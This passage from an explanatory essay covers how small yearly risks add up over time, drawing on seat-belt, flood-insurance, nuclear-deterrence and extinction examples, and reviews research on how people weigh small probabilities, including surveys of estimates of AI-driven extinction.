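| 0.18% | 1.8% | 14% | 17% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 55% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 80% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.98% | 99.997% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years is quicker and works well when the answer is small. For a yearly risk of 0.1%, it gives 10% over a century instead of the correct 9.5%. For 1% it gives 100%, which would make disaster certain, and for 2% it gives an impossible 200%. Multiplication gives the average number of disasters, which is higher than the chance of at least one because some centuries would have several.

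### Seat belts

Few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s, although most knew that belts prevented deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggested that the risk of any single trip was too small to worry anyone. They put the chance of dying on one trip at 1 in 3.5 million and the chance of a disabling injury at 1 in 100,000. Each safe trip also rewards people who leave the belt off, since they have avoided the trouble of wearing it without being hurt.

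The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. Over that many trips, the chance of death is about 1.1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33%. To test whether these totals would be more persuasive than the risks per trip, the psychologists recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly split them into two groups. One group read the risks per trip and the other read the totals.

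Of those who saw the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

But the groups read different advice as well as different time periods. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the figures from the effect of the advice. It also measured what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that people's good intentions would last through thousands more safe trips.

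Drivers were slow to start wearing seat belts. *Determining Risks with Statistics*, a 1985 article about this research, reported that about one in seven people buckled up. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, argues in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that people eventually started wearing belts mainly to avoid tickets and to set an example for their children.

A fair lifetime comparison also has to include the effort of taking the precaution over a lifetime. If fastening a seat belt takes five seconds, doing it on 40,000 trips takes about 56 hours. If belts prevent half of crash deaths, they lower the lifetime risk by about 0.6 percentage points, which is worth roughly 80 days to someone who would otherwise live another 40 years. Belts are clearly worth the trouble, and equally so on a single trip, because the time spent and the expected time gained are both 40,000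 times smaller. Similarly, a century's extinction risk should be compared with a century's spending on prevention.

### The 100-year flood

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Someone who takes the name literally may feel safe for decades after one, but the next year's risk is still 1%. About 37% of centuries would have no such flood, and about a quarter would have two or more. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 26%.

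People often don't protect themselves against rare losses of this kind. In an earlier experiment by Slovic's group, people playing a farm-management game could insure against five natural hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

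Stating the risk over a longer period can help. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) report two studies of this effect for flood risk in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*. People who saw the risk for a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than those who saw it for one year.

Slovic worried that such an effect would fade with experience. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested this in six high-stakes experiments, including decisions that people made repeatedly while seeing the results. Showing people the cumulative risk still encouraged them to protect themselves, and the effect was no smaller when they were learning from experience. A larger cumulative probability generally had more effect, but people were less sensitive to its size when the period was very long.

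According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, one experiment suggests that insurers should present a 1% yearly flood risk as 10% over ten years. A 0.1% yearly risk is only 1% over ten years, which might not persuade anyone, so insurers could instead quote 18% over 200 years. The arithmetic is right, but no homeowner will be exposed to the risk for 200 years. A 30-year figure is easier to defend because many people keep a house that long.

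The researchers also note that people may give less weight to a stated probability if they think the real one is changing, as it is for floods in a warming climate. The same problem affects estimates of the chance of nuclear war.

### Nuclear deterrence

Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, has spent years arguing that a small yearly risk of nuclear war is unacceptable because it accumulates. In *Rethinking National Security*, he writes that a yearly risk of 1 in 500 would come to nearly 1 in 6 over the 80-year life of a child born today, the same as Russian roulette. The formula gives 14.8%, which is closer to 1 in 7, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

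Hellman's own estimate is higher. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* treats each year since 1955 as the toss of a weighted coin, with heads meaning nuclear war. By 2021 the coin had landed tails 66 times in a row. This alone is weak evidence of the chance of heads, so Hellman also considers the times the coin "teetered" on its edge, above all during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He reaches this estimate by ruling out numbers that seem too high or too low. If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would be less than 1 in 500. If it were 0.1%, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. But at the rate of one major crisis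 in 66 years, those thousand years would contain about 15 crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, a child who lives 85 years has a 57% chance of experiencing one. At the low and high ends of Hellman's range, the chance is 25% and 92%. Hellman published an earlier estimate in 2008 of 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century. That estimate was based on only one way that deterrence could fail.

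The lack of a nuclear war is good evidence for the upper limit but not for the lower one. The chance of 66 years without nuclear war is 52% if the yearly risk is 1% and 94% if it is 0.1%, so the record fits either number. The case against 0.1% therefore depends on how close the Cuban missile crisis came to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at 1 in 100.

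| Chance that a Cuba-sized crisis leads to nuclear war | Chance of war in 15 crises | Yearly risk, with one crisis every 66 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Bundy) | 14% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 3 (Kennedy's lower figure) | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Bundy's figure implies a risk from such crises of only 1.5% over a century. Hellman has evidence that Bundy was too optimistic. American officials didn't know that the Soviet submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. Even so, the 1% estimate depends mostly on a judgement about one crisis, and the formula doesn't make that judgement more reliable.

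Hellman also admits that the risk is not constant. The worst month of the crisis probably accounted for over 10% of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of that time. But as long as the yearly risks are small, their total over a century depends on their average, so a few dangerous years among many calm ones can produce the same total as a steady risk.

A 57% lifetime risk of nuclear war is also not the same as a 57% lifetime risk of human extinction. Hellman describes nuclear war as the destruction of civilization, but a war that destroyed civilization could leave many survivors.

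### Extinction and car crashes

In spring 2016 several news outlets reported that people were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report written mainly by researchers at the Global Priorities Project. The report based this on a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, a figure from Nicholas Stern's British government review of the economics of climate change.

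A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction adds up to 9.5% over a century. In the Fortune article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, Geier (2016) compared this with an American's chance of dying in a car crash, which is 1 in 9,395 a year or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Geier's extinction figure is correct, but he compared a century with a lifetime and wrote 1 in 120 as 1.2% instead of 0.8%. Over a single year, extinction would be about nine times as likely as death in a car crash.

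The main problem was the 0.1% figure, because Stern had not estimated the chance of extinction. Economists often give less weight to costs and benefits in the distant future, partly because nobody may be alive to experience them, and Stern needed a number to account for that possibility. As Sandman explains, the report first described the figure as "suggested" by Stern's review, then called it an "estimate" in a prominent summary. An article in The Atlantic on 29 April centred on the comparison.

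A critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source, and the Global Priorities Project published a correction that linked to the criticism. The Atlantic then changed its article and added a note explaining that it had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate. The note gave the assumption as ".01", although 0.1% is .001. Fortune's article was still online without a correction in August 2026.

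The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post about how much weight the distant future deserves, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. If the risk were 0.01% a year, an American would be slightly less likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The comparison could still be true, but the 2016 report gave no good evidence for it.

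### When the yearly rate is uncertain

The formula is correct for a known, fixed yearly risk. If the yearly risk is uncertain, putting its average into the formula overstates the total risk.

Suppose you think the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The risk over a century is zero in the first case and 87% in the second, so your overall estimate should be halfway between, or 43%. Applying the formula to the average yearly risk of 1% would give 63%, which is too high.

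The two answers differ because each safe year is evidence for the lower rate. After *n* safe years, your degree of belief in the 2% rate should be

0.98<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ (1 + 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>).

| Safe years so far | Degree of belief in the 2% rate | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.2% |

This reasoning is straightforward for floods and for wars that leave survivors, but more controversial for extinction, because nobody could observe a year in which it happened.

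Uncertainty about the yearly rate makes little difference when the total risk is small. Someone who gives equal weight to Stern's 0.1% and to a rate ten times lower should expect a 5.3% risk over a century, and using the average of the two rates gives almost the same answer. The uncertainty matters much more over 10,000 years. At a fixed 0.1% a year, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long. With equal weight on the two rates, the chance is about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

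### Risks that don't repeat

A one-time danger should not be treated as a yearly risk that continues forever. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the 2016 report, distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from "transition risks", which come with a particular change. Asteroids and nuclear weapons are state risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI is mainly a transition risk, since people who survive its arrival may not face the same danger every year afterwards.

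Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. Most of the danger might come in the first decade or two, so this estimate doesn't imply a 65% risk over the century, as a 10% risk in each of ten decades would. The post adds that some risk could remain after the transition, particularly if no safe AI had a lasting advantage over its competitors.

People may also be unsure whether the danger exists at all. If superintelligence is impossible, it will be impossible every year. The post quotes the economist Talbot Page as saying that in such cases "there is only one 'trial'".

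Repeated risks lead to near-certain disaster only if they don't shrink fast enough. People who argue against taking any extinction risk often point to how repeated risks add up. *On extinction risk over time and AI* compares taking such risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. The risk is the same in every round, so the chance of surviving all hundred is about 1 in 83 million, and the prize hardly matters. If the yearly risk of extinction were instead 1% for the next ten years and then halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18%.

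### Double or nothing with the world

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered a hypothetical bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would take it and keep playing double or nothing, provided that the new Earth doubled the value and didn't take a place that people would eventually have settled anyway.

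Each flip multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. Someone who cares only about expected value should therefore accept the first flip, and should accept another after each win for the same reason.

| Flips | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
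| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

After ten flips the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anyone is left is about 1 in 840. The whole gain comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. Each further flip raises the expected value and makes it more likely that nothing will be left.

Cowen objected that the strategy would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. That outcome is possible after any fixed number of flips, but its probability approaches zero as the game goes on.

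A player can refuse the first flip without rejecting the arithmetic. The bet is worth taking only if a second Earth is worth more than 96% as much as the first. Many people would value it less, because it would add to what already exists, while losing the only Earth would end everything. Refusing is also consistent with using expected deaths to judge extinction risk. Adrian Kent's argument about colliders required only that a gamble be no better than getting its average result for certain. By that standard, one flip is no better than a guaranteed 1.02 Earths, and the standard allows it to be much worse than keeping the one we have.

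## Do people overreact or underreact to small chances of disaster?

People do both. Those who read that a loss has a 5% chance typically act as if the chance were about twice as large, but those who have only their own experience to go on often act as if a rare loss couldn't happen. Extinction is hard to classify because people can learn about it only from others, but they also live through every year without it.

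### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It replaces each probability with a decision weight, which measures how much an outcome counts in the choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give this formula for a loss with probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>δ</sup> ÷ (*p*<sup>δ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>δ</sup>)<sup>1/δ</sup>

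If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The smaller δ is, the further the two drift apart. The median value for losses was 0.69, so for a 5% chance,

*w* = 0.1266 ÷ (0.1266 + 0.9652)<sup>1.449</sup> = 0.1266 ÷ 1.136 = 0.111.

A stated 5% therefore counts as about 11%.

| Stated chance of a loss | Decision weight | Weight ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
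| 25% | 29.4% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |
| 95% | 85.0% | 0.9 |

The formula gives small chances extra weight, but it also shrinks the relative differences between them. Going from 5% to 10% doubles the expected loss but raises the weight by only about half.

A decision weight describes how much a chance influences someone's choices, not how likely they believe it is. Someone who acts as if a 5% chance were 11% may know that it is 5%, whereas someone who misjudges the chance of a run of heads is wrong about the chance itself.

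The numbers come from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. For the median student, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, although the expected loss is $5. In prospect theory, each extra dollar lost also hurts slightly less than the one before. With this effect included, the formula predicts a little over $8.

Tversky and Kahneman's formula works less well at 1%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, where the formula predicts $5, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, where it predicts $10. Tversky and Kahneman say the formula fits well only between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The 4% weight for a 1% chance is therefore an extrapolation. Applying any of these weights to extinction is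 a much larger extrapolation, because the students considered losses of at most $400.

Giving a small chance of loss extra weight can make sense when the loss would be ruinous, as with home insurance. Paying $8 to avoid an expected loss of $5 is harder to defend when the worst outcome is losing $100.

### Going without insurance

People don't always give small chances extra weight. If they did, insurance against rare disasters would be easy to sell, but most players of the farm-management game left themselves open to a 0.2% chance of losing the farm. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes experiments that may explain this. People treated a risk below some threshold as zero and would pay little or nothing to insure against it, but once the risk passed that threshold, they would pay far more than the expected loss.

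People with such a threshold barely distinguish between degrees of danger. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same premium on average whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. People will also pay more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, because only the first cut lets them feel safe.

A recent disaster can make people take seriously a risk they had ignored. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps, then declines as memories fade.

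### Learning from description or experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether the way people learn about a rare event affects their choices. They asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, before making one choice for real money.

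In one problem that resembled a small chance of disaster, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which has a slightly larger expected loss. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled its outcomes. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people underweight rare events.

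The main reason was that students stopped sampling early. The median was 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven tries. All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws, which reduces the weight of rare events because they are less likely to have happened recently. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

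Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected that this reflects bad luck in sampling, not a tendency to underweight rare events. Among the 13 students who saw the big loss at least as often as expected, 46% gambled, compared with 36% of those who had read the odds. The similar rates partly support the objection, but 13 people are too few to settle the matter. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't account for the whole effect. The distinction makes little practical difference for real disasters, because nobody can draw a few hundred more samples to learn the odds.

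Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same gap may exist between doctors and parents. A parent reads that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure after a common vaccination. The doctor knows the figure too, but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen.

People can learn about extinction risk only from descriptions, such as estimates, arguments and stories, because no one alive has experienced a human extinction. Prospect theory implies that people will give too much weight to a 5% chance that is described to them. But a lifetime of safe years may make them take the description less seriously, just as safe trips made drivers careless about seat belts. Sunstein writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases in which things did go wrong. For extinction, the available reminders, such as pandemics and nuclear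 near misses, are of smaller disasters.

### When the outcome is vivid

Prospect theory gives a 1% chance the same weight whatever the loss is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that nothing in the theory suggests the weights should change dramatically with the nature of a risk or how someone describes it, but experiments on emotion suggest that they do.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) propose in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that when an outcome stirs people's feelings, they respond strongly to the difference between impossible and possible, and between likely and certain, but hardly notice differences in between. In one of their experiments, which Sunstein recounts, people said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

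| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid a $20 penalty rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid a shock rose by less than half. People overpaid at 1%, but they were also surprisingly relaxed about a near-certain shock, and would pay less to avoid it than to avoid a near-certain loss of $20.

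Fear may not be the whole explanation. *Valuing Money and Things* argues that money is easier to combine with a probability because it is already a number. People can easily work out 1% of $20, but not 1% of an electric shock. Both explanations fit extinction, which is frightening and has no price.

Sunstein calls people's insensitivity to probability "probability neglect". In his experiment, 83 law students stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

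| Description of the cancer | Average payment at 1 in a million | Average payment at 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 | 173% |
| Vivid | $133 | $241 | 81% |

The risk was ten times larger in the second column of payments, so both groups increased their payments too little. The vivid description seemed to reduce the response further, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so this experiment only weakly supports a role for emotion.

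People can be equally worried by different probabilities even when they act differently in response to them. In one study that Sunstein cites, people changed how much they would pay for a risky investment depending on its chance of loss, but their reported worry barely changed. In others, volunteers waiting for a shock were more physically aroused when they expected a stronger shock, but the likelihood of receiving it made no difference. Someone might therefore be as frightened by a 1% chance of extinction as by a 10% chance, but still want governments to spend much more on the 10% risk.

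People's reactions to a danger can depend more on its source than on its size. The risk consultant Peter Sandman and his colleagues ran experiments on radiation from nuclear waste and from naturally occurring radon gas. At identical risk, people found the waste much more threatening. This "outrage" had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with normal risk levels reduced the effect, but it was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference.

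Sunstein advises governments to describe the worst case instead of quoting statistics when they want people to take a real danger more seriously. That may well work for extinction, but it would work almost as well for a one-in-a-million risk, so people's alarm would be weak evidence that they had understood the risk.

### Insensitivity to the number of deaths

Feelings also respond poorly to scale. Paul Slovic, who led the seat-belt study, has long argued that people feel the death of one person keenly but grow numb as the number of deaths rises. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing by calculation, where each increase in quantity adds value, from valuing by feeling, where quantity makes relatively little difference. The expected deaths from a 5% extinction risk, 415 million, are therefore meaningful only to someone who is calculating.

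*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment from January 2023 that asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Other participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and their median for extinction was 9.5%. Considering the city first made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see, but people still came nowhere near adjusting their answers in proportion to the number of deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who cared only about expected deaths should set a threshold 8,000 times lower for extinction. Even if they required certainty before making the city the highest priority,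 a 0.0125% chance of extinction would be enough.

The difference between a terrible catastrophe and extinction also seems small to most people. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted Derek Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. Most said no, as Parfit had predicted.

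| Version of the question | British people who thought the last step was worse | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile but don't die | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants have a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

Without a reminder about the future, most people thought the first step was worse than the second, and numbness alone doesn't explain why. The first step kills four times as many people, so anyone who counts only the living should consider it worse. But a short reminder about the future roughly doubled the minority who thought the second step was worse in both countries, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future at all. Among 28 people who named reducing existential risk as their most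 important cause, 86% thought the second step was worse without any reminder. They may sound more alarmed than the public about the same 5% chance partly because they have a bigger loss in mind.

### An audience before and after a talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the results of an anonymous survey that attendees answered before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both times.

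| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average chance | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The jump in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad bands and most stayed in the same one. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

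The audience was self-selected, and nearly half of the 89 said they already knew a great deal about the subject or were experts. Half of those who came are missing from the comparison. Some of the rest may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. There was no comparison group, and because people took the survey as they left, we don't know whether they still held the same view a month later. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so 60–80% is not their forecast for a world in which governments step in.

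### Does a higher chance go with more support for action?

In the Harvard audience, risk estimates and support both rose, but Kestin and Soares don't report whether they rose in the same people. Support didn't depend on a very high estimate. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the chance below 40%, and only 7% didn't agree that the risk should be a global priority, so at least 36% gave an estimate below 40% and still agreed.

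Comparisons between groups don't settle the question. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The gaps may reflect who was polled and how far AI had advanced by then as much as any difference in perceived risk. A newer survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses seven-point scales to measure whether people see AI as a risk or an opportunity and whether they think it needs regulation. Because these scales don't record probabilities, the survey can't show whether someone who puts the risk at 10% wants more regulation than someone who puts it at 1%.

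People can also agree that preventing extinction should be "a global priority" without weighing it against other goals. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight goals for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Only better transport and fewer car crashes ranked lower.

People gave preventing human extinction a low priority, even though their estimates of its likelihood were about as high as many experts'. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. They said the chance would have to be 30% and 40%, respectively, for preventing extinction to become the top priority.

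People don't seem to use these thresholds, even though the thresholds suggest that a higher estimate would win more support. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, while 71% set a threshold above their own estimate, so at least a third contradicted themselves by doing both. The question about the city halved people's thresholds but didn't change how they divided resources between preventing extinction and five other causes.

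Another experiment by Coleman and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of the estimate itself. They spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the size of a loss by its probability, expecting them to give extinction more priority. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in an untrained group, but the two groups gave extinction the same priority. If the estimate were driving support, the trained group's lower estimate should have meant less support. The lesson also taught that unlikely disasters can deserve attention, which might have raised support and hidden the drop. A cleaner experiment would tell randomly chosen groups that the chance is 1%, 5% or 20%, and ask each what it would give up to reduce that chance.

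## How much does the wording of the question change the estimate?

In one survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked the question differently. When researchers have varied the wording for AI experts, the typical answer has changed by a factor of about two, but those experiments changed the question much less.

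### The 2022 tournament

The survey was a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, or on extinction risk in general. Participants first gave their estimates privately, then debated them online in teams. The institute paid for accurate short-range forecasts and for explanations that teammates found useful.

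The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament asked about extinction by 2100, so it couldn't pay forecasters based on the outcome. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the alternative in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Forecasters gave their own estimates without a reward, then earned money for accurately predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. In a separate experiment with 1,500 people, those paid this way were about as accurate as those paid based on the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people who received no reward. But that experiment used short-range questions, and the tournament's best-known figures are the unrewarded estimates.

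The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median estimate of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters for the chance of human extinction by 2100. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

Months of debate changed these estimates very little. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger thinks news about AI safety may have contributed to the experts' drop.

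Neither group was a random sample. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to spend months on a tournament, which would lower the medians. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and their absence would raise the medians.

### The same people, asked again

During the tournament, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. They answered in percentages, giving median estimates of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. Karger at first thought the institute could have "just asked random people on the internet" instead of running the tournament.

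The institute then went back to the same sample with a different question. It showed people about ten reference events (familiar events of known probability) and asked them to fill in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Group and question | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
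|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, in 1-in-N form with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, from about the chance of flipping four heads in a row to about the chance of flipping 24. At today's population, expected deaths fell from 415 million to about 550.

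The estimated risk from AI relative to all causes barely changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and half of it in the second. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats, but not of the probability of either.

### Why did the estimates fall so far?

The second survey changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so the result can't show which change mattered. The order may also have mattered, because people who have just answered 5% and then see a list of very rare events may suspect that the researchers thought 5% was too high.

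Karger's team considered whether people had anchored on the examples, as people judging the marble bets seem to anchor on the chance of a single red marble. If so, the answer of 1 in 15 million reflects the listed examples more than people's beliefs about extinction.

Asking for a percentage can also anchor people's answers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the percentages people see in daily life, such as election forecasts, usually lie between 5% and 95%, while 1-in-N figures usually describe long shots such as winning the lottery. To someone thinking of a scale from 1 to 100, 5% may already seem tiny. Few people would think of writing 0.0000067%, which is a chance of 1 in 15 million.

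Rounding alone can't explain the first survey's median of 5%, however. A person who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million, but thought only in whole percentages, would have answered 0% or 1%. If asking for percentages raised the estimates, it must have done so by changing what people thought of as a small chance.

Many respondents may have thought only that extinction was very unlikely, then looked for a number that expressed this. On a percentage scale that number might be 5%, but next to the odds of being struck by lightning or becoming president, it would have to be far smaller.

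A follow-up survey gives this explanation some support. The institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people then gave extinction the lowest probability still on it. Karger says they may be bad at judging small chances, or may be "just trying to tell you that they think the risk is very low". Their answers clearly depended on the list, though several people are too few to explain a change in the median.

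Karger also recounts that a New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk. Asked whether that meant zero, Khan said no, maybe 15%. Khan apparently meant this to be reassuring, but it is close to the chance of dying in Russian roulette, and someone who heard only the number would have taken her for a pessimist.

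Finally, the examples may have helped people give better answers. Karger believes that most people can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, because few events in an ordinary day are that rare, and that examples across the whole range should help. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. The true figure for stings is around 1 in 50,000.

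The example raised the estimate here, so examples don't always push people towards smaller numbers. But one guess is weak evidence, and the example happened to be within a factor of six of the right answer. If bee stings had killed only 1 person in 50 million, an example of 1 in 300,000 could have made the guess worse.

There are also reasons to doubt that 1 in 15 million was the better answer for extinction. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for asteroids alone is 15 times the graduates' median for all causes combined. Salotti's much lower asteroid figure is compatible with their answer, but their answer also has to cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The 5% median could be far from the truth too.

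### Answers of 50%

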